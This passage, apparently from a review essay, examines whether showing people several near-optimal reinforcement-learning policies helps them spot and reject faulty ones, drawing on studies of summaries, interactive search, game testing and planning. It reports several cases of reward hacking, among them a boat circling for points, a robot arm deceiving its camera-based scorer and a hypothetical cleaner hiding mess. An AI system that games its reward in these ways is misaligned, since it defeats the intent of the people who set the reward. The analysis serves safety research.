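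Another option is to show where two policies disagree. Yotam Amitai and Ofra Amir describe a procedure for this in *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021). The program runs one policy and checks at every step what the other would do. When their actions differ, it follows each policy separately for a fixed number of steps and records both outcomes. It then returns to the first policy and continues to the next disagreement.

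For policies A and C, this procedure would produce clips of A steering around the vase and C driving through it. The procedure compares actions, so it needs no feature for the vase. But many disagreements are trivial, like those between the two staircase paths that differed in every move, so the program still has to choose which to show. Saulières says that Amitai and Amir look for differences in performance. If the proxy reward measures performance, the disagreement at the vase is worth only two points.

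*I Don't Think So* (2021) introduced a type of summary that compares two agents, and reports that these summaries made people better at identifying the superior agent when there was one. It leaves comparisons of more than two agents to future work. A menu of five policies has ten pairs, so a reviewer would need ten summaries to compare every pair. Saulières found 29 works on summarising policies, only two of which compare policies.

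### Text against video

A written summary can describe a pattern that would take many clips to show. In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) generate one with a language model. They record 50 episodes, and a rule-based program turns each observation and action into a sentence. GPT-4 Turbo then writes ten summaries of these records. They keep one that is fairly close to the average of the ten, to avoid text that is too vague or too specific.

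Six graduate students who work on reinforcement learning checked the generated summaries of six agents. They also watched videos and wrote their own summaries. The generated summaries covered about 81% of the students' points, counting partial matches as half, and the students judged about 82% of the generated points correct. According to one generated summary, the agent often checked for walls, but none of the students who reviewed it could confirm this.

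Admoni and colleagues then recruited 200 people online and analysed the answers of 192. The agents had to unlock a door in a small grid world. One headed efficiently for its goal, one could see only a three-by-three area, and one acted at random.

Each participant first watched two minutes of full episodes from one of the two trained agents, then rated a text summary and a HIGHLIGHTS-DIV video of that agent. 75.5% of participants preferred the text, and participants rated it higher on every question, including clarity, completeness and usefulness.

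In the second task, one group read text summaries and the other watched video summaries. For each agent, participants had to match the summary to one of three 20-second clips. Both groups beat random guessing. Their accuracy did not differ significantly for any agent, but the text group was more confident about the short-sighted agent.

People strongly preferred the text, but it did not clearly help them recognise an agent. The agents were easy to tell apart, with success rates of 93%, 77% and 0%, whereas policies on a near-optimal menu would be much more alike. Nobody in the study had to choose an agent to use. A written summary is also limited by the sentences it is based on. If the program that describes the robot's surroundings has no phrase for a broken vase, the language model receives no evidence that C broke one.

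*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) found nearly the opposite pattern with summaries of teams of agents. Its 20 participants answered questions about coordination better with the new summaries than with the older type, but showed only a limited preference for them. Ratings are therefore a poor substitute for testing people's understanding.

### What people infer from a summary

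A summary shows only a few situations, so the reviewer has to guess what the policy does in the rest. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, considered two ways a person might do this. The person might work out the agent's goal and predict the actions that serve it, which resembles inverse reinforcement learning, or find the most similar example and expect the same action, which resembles imitation learning. Lage and colleagues built summaries for each method by choosing the examples from which a computer model using that method would learn most.

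They then tested 147 people in two settings. In one, an agent chose HIV treatments based on six blood measurements, with the names of the disease and drugs disguised. In the other, an agent moved over coloured tiles. Each person saw one summary and predicted the agent's action in nine new situations.

| Setting | Summary for imitation | Summary for inferring goals | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
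| HIV treatment | 45% correct | 33% | 25% |
| Coloured tiles | 38% | 37% | 20% |

In the HIV task, 78% of participants described matching new cases to similar examples, and only one described inferring goals. Summaries built for inferring goals therefore didn't suit the method most people used, and accuracy with them was significantly lower. In the coloured-tile task, participants used a mixture of methods, and the type of summary made no significant difference.

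Even with the better type of summary, people got more than half of their predictions wrong. Computer models with matching summaries got between 67% and 100% right on the same questions. People sometimes used features the researchers hadn't intended, such as the shape of a bar chart or an agent's distance from the centre of the screen.

Someone reviewing the delivery robot could make either kind of mistake. A person who infers goals may watch C steer around two heavy chairs and conclude that it avoids objects and would not hit a vase. But C may avoid chairs only because hitting them would slow it down.

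### Letting choices steer the search

The menu need not be final. In interactive search, a person picks a favourite, and the program generates new options based on that choice.

Sfikas and colleagues adapted MAP-Elites for this purpose. Their archive has 4,096 cells, but the search works from a window of nine by nine cells. The program shows four floor plans from the window, the user picks one, and the window moves to centre on it. The program then picks parents from the window 10,000 times, adds their altered copies to the archive wherever they belong, and shows four more plans.

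The test case for the system was an apartment with ten indoor and outdoor spaces. The two descriptors measured how compact the rooms were and how close the walls came to meeting at right angles. All 12 users were simulated by formulas that always picked the plan with the highest score, and four of the formulas changed how they scored plans after five choices.

After ten choices, ordinary MAP-Elites had filled more of the archive than the interactive version in all 12 experiments. But the plans in the interactive archive suited the simulated user better on average, in all 12 experiments with the corner rule and in ten of the 12 with k-medoids. The search was delayed when the simulated user's preferences reversed, because the window had to retrace its path.

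All these tastes were combinations of the two descriptors, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a person cares about something else. If the robot's route were the only descriptor, C could replace A in the archive even after the owner had picked A. The owner's favourite would then be missing from the next menu.

Hagg and colleagues address a similar problem, in which the search drifts away from what the user selected. They compress the policies' parameters into a two-dimensional map and give each new candidate a drift score:

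drift = distance to nearest selected / (distance to nearest selected + distance to nearest rejected)

A candidate that is 1 unit from a selected policy and 3 units from a rejected one has a drift of 0.25. The program lowers a candidate's performance score in proportion to its drift, but keeps the candidate if its cell has no alternative.

These users were also simulated. A rule selected every path that left the inner ring of a maze through one chosen exit out of three. The table shows the share of paths in the later archive that used that exit.

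| Candidates | No selection | Restart from selected paths | Drift penalty | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paths given as lists of points | 33% | 65% | 58% | 72% |
| Neural networks steering a robot | 33% | 44% | 60% | 60% |

The neural networks were harder to steer because a small change in a network's weights could send the robot through a different exit. Hagg and colleagues tested only one round of selection, but a real design process would have several. They also warn that a user who misclassifies a solution would cause unexpected behaviour.

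In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), ten experts gave feedback on robot behaviours using both an interactive display of groups and a standard display of pairs. With groups, they expressed 86.7% more preferences in the same time, and the policies trained on those preferences were better in seven of ten sessions. But the experts judged by a criterion the researchers gave them, and their feedback trained a single policy. The study therefore supports comparing behaviours in groups, but doesn't show that people can steer a search towards a preference of their own.

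### Choosing actions instead of policies

A person can also choose among actions while the policy is running. *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Tang, Modi and colleagues, 2020) proposes a set-valued policy, which gives a clinician several nearly equivalent actions in each state. The clinician can then consider side effects or the patient's wishes, which the reward omits.

Deciding which actions are nearly equivalent is harder than it looks. Suppose the delivery robot's owner may choose any action that sacrifices at most 5% of the best return still available. At the start, that return is 100. Waiting for one second reduces it to 99, so waiting is allowed. But the robot is then in the same place with the same options, so the owner could keep choosing to wait forever. The rule allows this because the return for waiting is calculated as if every later choice will be the best one.

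Tang and colleagues assume the worst permitted choices instead. The value of a state is

V(s) = min Q(s, a), over the permitted actions a

where Q also assumes the worst permitted choices later on. They require V(s) ≥ (1 − ζ) V*(s) in every state, where V*(s) is the best achievable value. Setting ζ = 0.05 resembles setting α = 0.95, except that the limit covers every possible mixture of permitted actions.

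Their algorithm permits an action if its worst-case value meets this limit. It is guaranteed to find a unique solution if rewards are never negative and no state can occur twice. Repetition is a problem for the waiting robot. If waiting is forbidden, a single wait loses only one point and so meets the limit. Once waiting is permitted, the owner could wait forever, so waiting no longer meets the limit. Tang and colleagues suggest adding time information to the state so that no state repeats.

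The method was applied to records of 20,940 intensive-care patients with sepsis. Every four hours, the policy could choose among up to 25 combinations of fluids and vasopressors, and the reward depended only on survival. With ζ = 0.05, half the states had more than one permitted action. By two estimates, the set-valued policy's value was about 3% and 8% below that of the best policy found. Sicker patients had fewer options on average.

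For some patients, the method rated very high doses of both drugs as nearly equivalent to no treatment. Tang and colleagues suggest that these patients were so ill that either choice led to a similar outcome. A clinician would be unlikely to consider the two interchangeable, which is a reason to involve clinicians in the choice. A critical-care physician on the team helped interpret the results, but the study did not test having clinicians choose from the sets.

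Choosing individual actions avoids having to summarise a whole policy, because the person sees the actual patient and only the current options. It also gives the person far more freedom, since a set-valued policy with two options at each of 18 decisions allows over 260,000 treatment sequences. But someone has to be present for every decision, which is feasible in a hospital where decisions come every four hours, but not for an agent moving through a corridor and acting every second. The person must also be able to foresee the consequences of each action.

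Choosing a whole policy takes one decision, but the person has to predict how it will behave in situations the menu didn't show. Switching between policies can also fail, even if each one is near-optimal. A robot that kept switching between A and B could drive back and forth at the junction and never deliver the parcel.

### Choosing among trade-offs

Multi-objective reinforcement learning keeps several rewards separate instead of adding them up. Its algorithms often return the Pareto front, which contains every policy that no other policy beats on one objective without doing worse on another. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) recommends that designers who need several policies also design a way for the user to select one.

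If the delivery robot's objectives are speed and an intact vase, the Pareto front contains A and C. It excludes B because A also leaves the vase intact and is a second faster. An owner who would prefer B's right-hand corridor because it is quieter never sees that option. A Pareto front shows trade-offs between the listed objectives, whereas a diverse near-optimal set can include alternatives that are slightly worse on all of them.

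People often present a front by plotting each policy by its scores, but policies with similar scores can behave differently. If B also took 12 seconds, A and B would appear as the same point. *Objective-Behavior Alignment* (Mone, Osika and colleagues, 2026) proposes measurements and plots to highlight differences in behaviour along the front that the scores don't reveal. *What Lies beyond the Pareto Front?* (Osika, Zatarain Salazar and colleagues, 2023) reviews other aids, including visualisation and methods that search the solutions for patterns, and describes interactivity and explainability as emerging research directions.

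A program can also find the best policy for a user without showing the whole front. *Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback* (2023) does this by asking the user to compare policies. It represents each policy by a set of trajectories, because comparing single trajectories can't establish which policy the user prefers. Its guarantees are mathematical and depend on people answering as the model assumes.

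*Multi-Objective Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Infectious Disease Control* (2020) describes a tool that, at each decision point in an epidemic, computes the best policy for each of several weightings of the objectives and simulates the range of costs that could follow. Policymakers compare these projections to choose a policy, but they commit only to its next action and can choose differently at the next decision point.

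## When seeing several policies can expose an unacceptable one

The argument for showing people several solutions comes from public planning. In *Modeling to Generate Alternatives*, Brill, Chang and Hopkins (1982) discuss mathematical models for decisions such as how a region should use its land. These models always omit some issues, because they are hard to quantify, unknown, or kept private by decision makers. A model also often has many solutions that are nearly equal on the issues it includes but involve drastically different decisions, and some of these may be much better than others on the omitted issues. Brill and colleagues conclude that a model should generate a few alternatives that do well on the modelled issues and differ greatly from one another.

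Their method is called Hop, Skip and Jump. Chang, Brill and Hopkins (1981), in *Methods for Generating Alternative Solutions to Water Resources Planning Problems*, apply it to a wastewater system. It starts by finding the cheapest plan. To get the next one, it solves

minimise Σ xₖ, subject to cost ≤ T

where the sum covers every variable that was above zero in an earlier plan, such as the capacity of a treatment plant at one site. T is a cost limit, set in their tests at 5% or 10% above the minimum for instance, so it does the same job as α. The program therefore avoids what earlier plans used, as far as the budget allows. Chang and colleagues also point out that the best plan in reality may be one that the model considers inferior on every objective it includes, as policy B was when the only objectives were speed and an intact vase.

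In *Generating Alternative Solutions for Dynamic Programming Models of Water Resources Problems*, Hopkins, Brill and Wong (1981) used a model to assign land uses to parts of the Hickory Creek watershed in Illinois. The model maximised the economic value of the land after flood damage within the watershed, but ignored the water that flowed downstream. The optimal plan had a peak outflow of about 20,000 cubic feet per second. Five alternatives, all within 10% of the optimal value, had peak outflows between 18,000 and 30,000. A planner who cared about flooding downstream would find these plans very different, although the model rated them almost equally.

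The example also shows a risk, because one alternative was 50% worse than the optimum on the omitted issue, while at least one other was slightly better. Generating alternatives adds both better and worse options, so the benefit depends on someone choosing a better one. Hopkins and colleagues did not test whether planners would do so, and wrote that only attempts with real or simulated problem-solvers could show whether the approach was useful. The next section discusses later experiments on this by Brill, Flach and colleagues (1990), reported in *MGA*.

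### Three benefits of a menu

Much the same argument applies to policies, with the proxy reward in place of the planning model and a broken vase in place of a flood downstream. But a menu of policies can help the robot's owner in three ways.

If she watches only policy C, she may miss its fault because she is looking at the parcel. Watching A and C side by side can help her notice it, because the swerve in one clip draws her attention to what happens at the same spot in the other.

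A menu can also give her an acceptable replacement. If she rejects C and has no other policy, she must train a new one or go without a robot. With A on the menu, she can use A the same day.

Finally, she may learn that the reward is incomplete. Once she knows that it ignores vases, she can add a penalty and retrain. Chang and colleagues recommend this for planning models. If the alternatives reveal a missing objective that someone can quantify, the analyst can add it and generate a new set.

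Comparing two policies that break different objects can reveal both faults without providing an acceptable replacement. The tokamak physicists learned from a single controller that their reward was incomplete, so a fair test of a menu of policies has to compare it with careful inspection of one policy.

### Four conditions

Four conditions must hold for the owner to recognise the fault in C and, as a result, end up with an acceptable policy. The collection must contain an acceptable policy, and that policy must reach the menu. The fault in C must be visible in what she sees, and she must recognise it as a fault. If each condition held 80% of the time when the earlier ones did, all four would hold 41% of the time.

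An acceptable policy may be missing because the search never found it or because the archive kept a policy with a higher return instead. The search method also affects which differences appear. In Chang and colleagues' wastewater problem, Hop, Skip and Jump mostly varied how centralised the system was, while a random method kept the number of plants similar but varied their locations. A resident who objected to a plant on one site would probably learn more from the random method's plans.

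The third condition fails when every clip hides the same thing. Skalse and colleagues mention a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead moved between the object and the camera, which tricked the model that scored it. If people compared policies using clips from that camera, the false grasp might look much like a real one. Adding a second camera might expose the difference, but adding more policies would not help.

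Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, suggests another way to expose faults, which is to use quality-diversity search to generate test situations instead of policies. For the delivery robot, the search could move the vase, add other fragile objects or block a corridor, and look for situations in which the policies on the menu behave differently.

Whether a reviewer recognises an unacceptable policy depends on what she already has in mind. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) summarise evidence that decision makers tend to leave much of a decision unconsidered. They also cite a study in which people who thought about their values represented a decision more fully than people who focused on the alternatives. This is a reason for the owner to write down what she cares about before she sees the menu of policies, and then use the menu to look for things she missed.

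### When a loophole sets the threshold

The near-optimality threshold can remove the acceptable policy before anyone sees it. In the vase example this was a minor problem, because A's return was only 2% below C's. Suppose instead that a loophole earns 120 and the intended behaviour earns 100. Then v* is 120, and the minimum return is

0.9 × 120 = 108 for α = 0.9

0.8 × 120 = 96 for α = 0.8

The intended behaviour meets the return threshold only if α is at most its return divided by the loophole's. In this example, it meets the threshold at α = 0.8 but not at α = 0.9, where every policy in the set must use the loophole or something else with a similarly high return.

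| Return from the loophole | Largest α that admits an intended return of 100 |
|---|---|
| 105 | 0.95 |
| 120 | 0.83 |
| 200 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 |

The designer can't look up the right row, because she doesn't know that the loophole exists. Better optimisation can also rule out the behaviour she intended. While the best policy found earns 100, α = 0.9 sets the minimum at 90, and the intended behaviour passes easily. Once training produces a policy that exploits the loophole, the minimum rises to 108 and the intended behaviour fails.

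Skalse and colleagues describe experiments with a similar pattern, in which the proxy reward and the true reward rise together at first, and then the true reward suddenly collapses while the proxy keeps rising. In such cases, the policies worth showing to a person come from just before the collapse, but a strict threshold based on the final proxy return would exclude them.

Lowering α also has a drawback. At α = 0.8, clumsy versions of the loophole that earn 96 or more also qualify. There may be many of them, and an algorithm that maximises diversity could fill the set with them. The intended behaviour can lose only four points and still qualify, which limits how much it can vary.

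A designer who has a trustworthy example of the task can base the minimum score on that example instead of on v*. If a person performs the task and earns 100, the designer can set the minimum at 90% of that score. A policy that exploits the loophole still passes, but the intended behaviour now passes too.

### The boat that did not finish the race

A real case has almost the same numbers. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players are supposed to finish the course quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just after they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored 20% higher on average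 than human players.

OpenAI gives no raw scores, but if the human average is set to 100, the agent's average is 120. If 120 is close to the best achievable score, a policy that matched the human average would fail a threshold of α = 0.9 and pass one of 0.8.

However, the 20% figure compares the agent with human players, who may not have played optimally. OpenAI also states that the agent scored higher than is possible by completing the course normally, but does not report by how much. The best normal race might therefore score 101 or 119 on this scale, and only a score of at least 108 would pass at α = 0.9. DeepMind (2020) describes going in circles as the optimal policy under this reward. If so, v* comes from exploiting the loophole, and a boat that circled more skilfully would raise the threshold further.

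The boat's fault is also so easy to see that anyone who knew the game was a race would reject the policy after watching it for a few seconds, even without an alternative to compare it with. OpenAI suggests that a very small amount of human feedback might have prevented the behaviour. A menu would help here mainly by offering a replacement, which a strict α could remove. OpenAI did not train a diverse set of policies, so the case illustrates the threshold problem but is not evidence about menus.

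### The chance of finding an acceptable policy

The next two calculations are illustrations with invented numbers. Suppose that each training run has a 2% chance of producing an acceptable strategy. The chance that 20 independent runs produce at least one is

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33

Two times out of three, none of the owner's 20 policies would be acceptable. She would need 114 runs for a 90% chance of getting at least one acceptable policy.

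Real runs may do worse because they share a reward, a network design and a training algorithm. Suppose the 2% is an average over tasks, with each run having a 20% chance of success on one task in ten and no chance on the rest. Then at least one of 20 runs will succeed on only about 10% of tasks, and adding more runs hardly helps.

A diversity method is useful here if it raises each run's chance of finding A. If avoiding known strategies raised that chance from 2% to 10%, the chance of finding A at least once in 20 runs would be 88%. But the diversity measure has to distinguish A from the strategies already found. If it treats A and C as the same, then once the method has found C, it will tend to avoid A too, and the chance per run could fall below 2%.

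### More options, more mistakes

A larger menu also gives the reviewer more chances to make a mistake. Suppose that nine policies are bad, and that she wrongly passes each one with an independent probability of 0.1. The chance that she passes at least one is

1 − 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.61

How much this matters depends on the other policies she can choose from. The table assumes that she always approves an acceptable policy, that every bad policy has a higher return than the acceptable one, and that she picks the policy with the highest return among those she approves.

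| Menu | Picks an acceptable policy | Picks a bad policy | Rejects everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bad | 0% | 10% | 90% |
| One acceptable, one bad | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| One acceptable, nine bad | 39% | 61% | 0% |
| Nine bad | 0% | 61% | 39% |

Adding one acceptable policy to one bad policy is a clear improvement, but adding eight more bad ones undoes most of it. If she picked at random among the policies she approved, instead of taking the one with the highest proxy return, the chance of a bad choice from the menu of ten would fall from 61% to 35%, which is a reason not to use proxy return as a tie-breaker.

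The 61% figure also assumes that her errors are independent, so it applies when each policy has a different fault. A successful search for variety tends to produce such policies. If all nine policies break the same vase, she will probably notice either every time or never, and the chance that she passes at least one stays close to 10%.

Comparing clips might also make her more accurate, since each clip shows what another policy did differently. But her error rate per policy would have to fall from 10% to about 1.2% for a menu of nine bad policies to be no riskier than a single bad one.

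### Does diverse search produce more loopholes?

The calculation leads to an objection to the whole approach. A program that looks for many different ways to earn a high return will also find many different ways to exploit a bad reward. Lehman cites an example from image recognition, in which Nguyen and colleagues used a quality-diversity algorithm to search for images that a neural network would confidently misclassify. A single run produced many different ones. Such images are useful to someone testing the network, but someone who wanted one good image from each category would have received a set of fakes.

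Diversity can also be optimised to an extreme. Lehman mentions algorithms that aim for a good enough result instead of the best one, on the theory that side effects often come from extreme optimisation. With α below 1, DOMiNO and similar methods accept less than the highest return, but they then make the policies as different as the minimum return allows, which may produce a different kind of strange behaviour.

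If the owner rejects every policy whose faults she can see, any bad policies that remain have faults she can't see, and they may also be the most persuasive. The problem is more serious when her choices steer the search. Lehman gives the example of a cleaning robot that might learn to hide the mess under a rug if a person judges it by a quick glance at the room.

Lehman thinks that involving people during an evolutionary search could help with nearly all of the safety problems he reviews, including side effects and reward hacking. But choosing among candidates becomes monotonous and exhausting, so researchers often train a model to predict the person's choices. That model is another proxy for what the person wants, and the search may find loopholes in it too.

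Nobody knows how often diverse search makes matters worse in practice. Lehman observes that simulated robots are nearly always placed in worlds that contain only what the task needs, so side effects are often impossible by design. A walking robot on an empty plane can't break a vase, however many gaits it learns. Researchers also tend to fix loopholes while setting up an experiment and leave them out of the paper. Lehman considers it an open question whether methods that search for variety raise different safety concerns from methods that optimise one objective.

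### When the reviewer rejects every option

A defender of menus can reply that the owner learns something by rejecting every option. If she sees only C and rejects it, she may blame the broken vase on an unlucky training run. If she sees nine policies that take different routes and each damages something, she has much stronger evidence that the reward is wrong. She can then change it before any robot enters the building.

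The reply is reasonable, but it assumes that she notices the faults. In the table, she rejects a single bad policy 90% of the time but rejects all nine only 39% of the time. Even if she rejects every policy, that doesn't prove that the reward makes acceptable behaviour impossible, because the search may have missed an acceptable policy or the program that chose the menu may have left one out.

The rejections she does make can partly make up for this. With an error rate of 10%, she rejects about eight of the nine bad policies on average. If she records a reason each time, such as "breaks the vase" or "blocks the fire exit", she or a program can check the remaining policies for the same faults. This catches a policy that she passed by oversight, but not one whose fault differs from all the others. She must also be able to choose none of them. If her instructions are to pick the best of nine,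 she may pick the least harmful policy, and nobody will learn that she would have rejected it on its own.

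## What studies with people and testers show

### Searching for exploits in a hockey game

The study that comes closest to giving people a menu of reinforcement-learning policies took place at the video-game company Electronic Arts. Testers there play unfinished versions of the ice hockey game EA SPORTS NHL 26 to find exploits, weaknesses in the computer-controlled goalie that let a player score too easily. They have to search again whenever the developers change the goalie. In *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026) trained agents to do part of this work.

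Each agent controls one forward against the goalie, using the same sticks and buttons as a human player. It acts only once every five frames, and the program smooths its stick movements, so it can't rely on superhuman reactions. It receives a reward for each goal, plus extra rewards for moving the puck closer to the net and for taking promising shots.

Fuchs and colleagues trained 20 agents independently with this reward alone, each from a different random starting point, and the agents learned only two strategies. Nine learned to take a snapshot, a quick type of shot, from the left side of the goal, and the other 11 learned a backhand shot from the right. To find a third strategy this way, developers would probably have to fix the goalie's response to these two and then train again.

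The new method, RAID, stops rewarding strategies that it has already found. Once an agent has finished training, the program lets it play until it has scored 100 goals, then records its average shot position and its most common shot type. Later agents get no reward for a goal if an earlier strategy used the same type of shot from within 2 metres. In symbols, a goal with shot type k from position x earns a reward only if, for every earlier strategy j,

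k ≠ kⱼ or ‖x − xⱼ‖ > 2 metres

A wrist shot from the same spot as an earlier backhand therefore still counts as a new strategy. Testers can also start the list with known strategies that they want the agents to avoid. The program doesn't list an agent that scores on fewer than 10% of its attempts, because a later agent might use the same position and shot type more successfully.

Like RSPO, this method requires a minimum difference and then maximises the return. Its threshold is a distance on the ice, which a tester can understand and change without knowing reinforcement learning. Fuchs and colleagues chose 2 metres after talking to the game's developers. They argue that DOMiNO's setting, a fraction of the best achievable return, would be much harder for testers to adjust.

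On a single PC, RAID took 14 hours to train ten agents in one run and 48 hours to train 30 in another. The first ten rounds produced both of the ordinary patterns and eight more strategies. New strategies then became rarer. In the 30-agent run, 19 agents passed the 10% mark, but only three of the last 11 did.

Fuchs and colleagues showed the results of their first run to the development team, and six of the strategies matched exploits that human testers had already found. The agents could still use these exploits because they were playing an outdated version of the game. This is good evidence that a diverse search can find faults that professionals care about. Fuchs and colleagues don't give the total number of known exploits, so we can't tell what share of them RAID found. They also don't say which strategies were the exploits, to keep players from using them.

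The study doesn't show that RAID helped anyone notice a fault. The company already knew about the six exploits, and recognising a familiar one is easier than spotting a new one. Fuchs and colleagues did not run a controlled comparison, which would give some testers RAID's strategies, give others the same amount of time with the game or with videos of ordinary agents, and count the exploits each group identified.

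A tester also has an easier job than the owner of the delivery robot. If six out of ten strategies are exploits, recognising four of them is useful to a tester, but an owner who misses two bad policies may choose one of them.

### What the two-metre rule missed

Some agents surprised the researchers by scoring without shooting. The program recorded a strategy only when the agent shot the puck, so these goals never reached the list of known strategies, and later agents could earn rewards for them again. The description of behaviour left out goals without a shot, just as a descriptor that records only the robot's route leaves out the vase. People found the omission by examining the results, and Fuchs and colleagues fixed it by using the puck's last position before the goal when there is no shot. They see the episode as a sign of how hard it is to define an exploit before anyone has seen it.

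Averaging each agent's shot positions caused another problem. The eighth agent in the shorter run shot from either of two places, depending on where it started. About a third of its 100 shots were more than 2 metres from its average position, so later agents could still earn rewards for copying those shots. Fuchs and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which an agent divides its shots equally between two positions more than 4 metres apart. If the positions are at 0 and 5 metres along a line, the average is 2.5 metres. The rule then withholds rewards for goals from between 0.5 and 4.5 metres, where this agent never shoots, and still rewards goals from both places where it does. Fuchs and colleagues suggest grouping an agent's shots into clusters before comparing them.

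A simple descriptor can also produce variety that it doesn't measure. In the longer run, two agents shot from almost the same position, one with a backhand and the other with a snapshot, and they skated there from opposite sides to set up their shots. The descriptor ignores how an agent approaches the goal, but different shots require different approaches. In the delivery example, by contrast, the robot can take the left-hand route with or without breaking the vase.

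The two runs found mostly similar strategies, though in a different order, and the eighth strategy in each run was missing from the other. So if a developer changes the goalie to block an exploit and RAID no longer finds it, the repair may have worked, or the new run may have missed the exploit. Running the old agent again doesn't settle the question, because a slight change in the goalie's behaviour can confuse the agent even if the weakness is still there. A tester therefore has to copy the strategy by hand. Similarly, if the robot's owner adds a penalty for broken vases and trains a new set of policies, a fault's absence from the new set is only weak evidence that the fault is gone.

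### Different alternatives compared with similar ones

Hopkins and colleagues had not tested whether generating alternatives helps planners. In *MGA* (1990), Brill and colleagues present experimental evidence on the narrower question of whether the alternatives need to differ from one another. They compare a few different alternatives with a set of similar ones, such as an analyst might get from sensitivity analysis (changing a model's assumptions slightly and solving it again). They conclude that people working with models make better decisions when they receive the different alternatives.

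The 1990 study used an airline scheduling problem and an interactive interface, according to *Exploring near-optimal energy systems with stakeholders* (Vågerö, van Greevenbroek and colleagues, 2025). The abstract of the 1990 paper gives the direction of the result but not the number of participants, the performance measure or the effect size, so it is unclear how strong the evidence is.

Seeing three policies might help the robot's owner only because she looks at the corridor three times. If so, three near-copies of C would help her as much as A, B and C. The 1990 result suggests that the differences between the options also matter. It may not carry over to policies, because a person can study a schedule on a page but can see a policy's behaviour only when it runs. The study also compared two kinds of set, so it doesn't show whether several options are better than one.

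Neither these experiments nor the hockey study compared the number of faults caught by reviewers randomly assigned to see one policy or several. The studies of flight plans and energy systems below, which concern plans instead of policies, did not run a comparable test either.

### Pilots who saw a poor suggestion first

A randomised experiment with airline pilots shows that people can examine a better alternative and still choose a poor one. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) gave 30 pilots four problems in which bad weather lay on the planned route. The pilots averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying.

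Ten pilots sketched new routes on a map, and the computer worked out details such as fuel and arrival time. Another ten could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the computer for the shortest route within those limits. The last ten had both tools, and the computer also suggested a route at the start of each problem.

The third problem was a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio through scattered thunderstorms. The computer treated the weather forecast as certain and suggested an eastern route between two severe storms, which might have grown and merged. Layton and colleagues deliberately picked a case where the computer's suggestion was poor, and they considered a western route more reasonable.

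| Tool | Explored more than one kind of route in detail | Chose the poor eastern route |
|---|---|---|
| Sketching only | 5 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Sketching and routes on request | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Both, with an automatic suggestion | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The last column suggests that the computer's routes influenced the pilots, but the groups were small. If the tools made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least as wide as the one between one in ten and four in ten about 30% of the time. The difference in how many pilots explored several kinds of route, however, is statistically significant.

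Nine of the ten pilots given an automatic suggestion explored more than one kind of route, including at least three of the four who chose the poor route, so blind trust in the computer can't explain those pilots' choice.

The pilots thought aloud, which gives some idea of what went wrong. Several of those given an automatic suggestion worked out a western route, saw moderate turbulence forecast for its last third, and rejected the route for that reason alone. They then accepted the eastern route by default, apparently without considering how uncertain the forecast was for the storms on either side. One said afterwards that he would prefer the western route.

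A pilot who had only the sketching tool also chose the eastern route. He picked one waypoint at a time, each time avoiding the nearest storm, and never compared the complete routes. He too said afterwards that the western route was clearly better, so both men could recognise the better plan but didn't do so when they had to choose.

The computer's suggestions helped in other problems. In the second problem, four of the ten pilots who only sketched flew south of a storm, where headwinds added about eight minutes to the trip and increased fuel use by about 3%. Three pilots in that group had not looked at the winds. With the computer's help, 19 of the other 20 pilots took the more efficient northern route.

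In the first problem, 18 of the 20 pilots who could get routes from the computer accepted its suggestion, and none of the 20 worked out a different kind of route in detail. Six of the ten who only sketched routes stayed further from the storm. Drawing the route section by section made them zoom in where it passed close to the storm, and they began to consider that the forecast might be wrong. All these routes were reasonable, but the experiment shows that how people obtain an option affects how closely they inspect it.

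*Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, which covers 27 flight dispatchers and 30 pilots, similarly reports that a poor recommendation early in a person's own evaluation could strongly influence them towards a poor decision.

A pilot can see a whole flight plan on a map, but the robot's owner has to work out what a policy does from clips, so she may depend even more on the program's recommendation. Suppose the program first shows her policy C, labelled as the best, and then policy A. She might reject A because it is two seconds slower and return to C without checking it for damage. Showing the policies without a recommendation and making the same checks on each would be sensible, but Layton and colleagues did not test this.

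### Residents designing an energy system

Vågerö and colleagues tested a much larger set of options with the public in Longyearbyen, a town on the Arctic islands of Svalbard that has shut its coal power plant and now relies on diesel. Over five days in March 2024, they asked people in places such as cafés, the library and the grocery store to design a future energy system. The 126 participants made up about 5% of the town's population.

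A model had computed 56,050 workable systems in advance, costing up to 125% more than the cheapest. Participants used five sliders to set the investment in wind power, solar power, imported green fuels, heat storage and hydrogen. Whenever someone moved a slider, the program recalculated how far the others could move, so every possible setting described a workable system. The screen also showed seven consequences, including emissions, electricity prices and how vulnerable the system was to disruption.

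After submitting a design, the participants said which of these consequences had mattered most to them. About 69% named emissions, 49% vulnerability and 47% the electricity price. On average, people who prioritised a consequence chose systems that did better on it than other people's systems did, except for the price of heat. So people could use their priorities to choose among thousands of near-optimal options, typically in 5 to 20 minutes, though a researcher was always there to answer questions.

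The participants were much less consistent about cost. Half chose a system that cost at least 91% more than the cheapest, but when asked directly how much extra they would accept, they gave a median answer of 15%. Vågerö and colleagues suggest that the total cost may not have seemed real to people. Some may also have expected not to pay it, because the Norwegian government heavily subsidises the town.

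This gap makes it harder to choose a threshold such as α by asking people. If the designers had shown only systems within the 15% limit, they would have hidden at least half of the designs that people chose. But if they had treated 91% as an acceptable increase, they might have planned a system that nobody would pay for. A robot's owner could likewise say she would accept a 5% loss of return and then choose a policy that loses far more, or the reverse.

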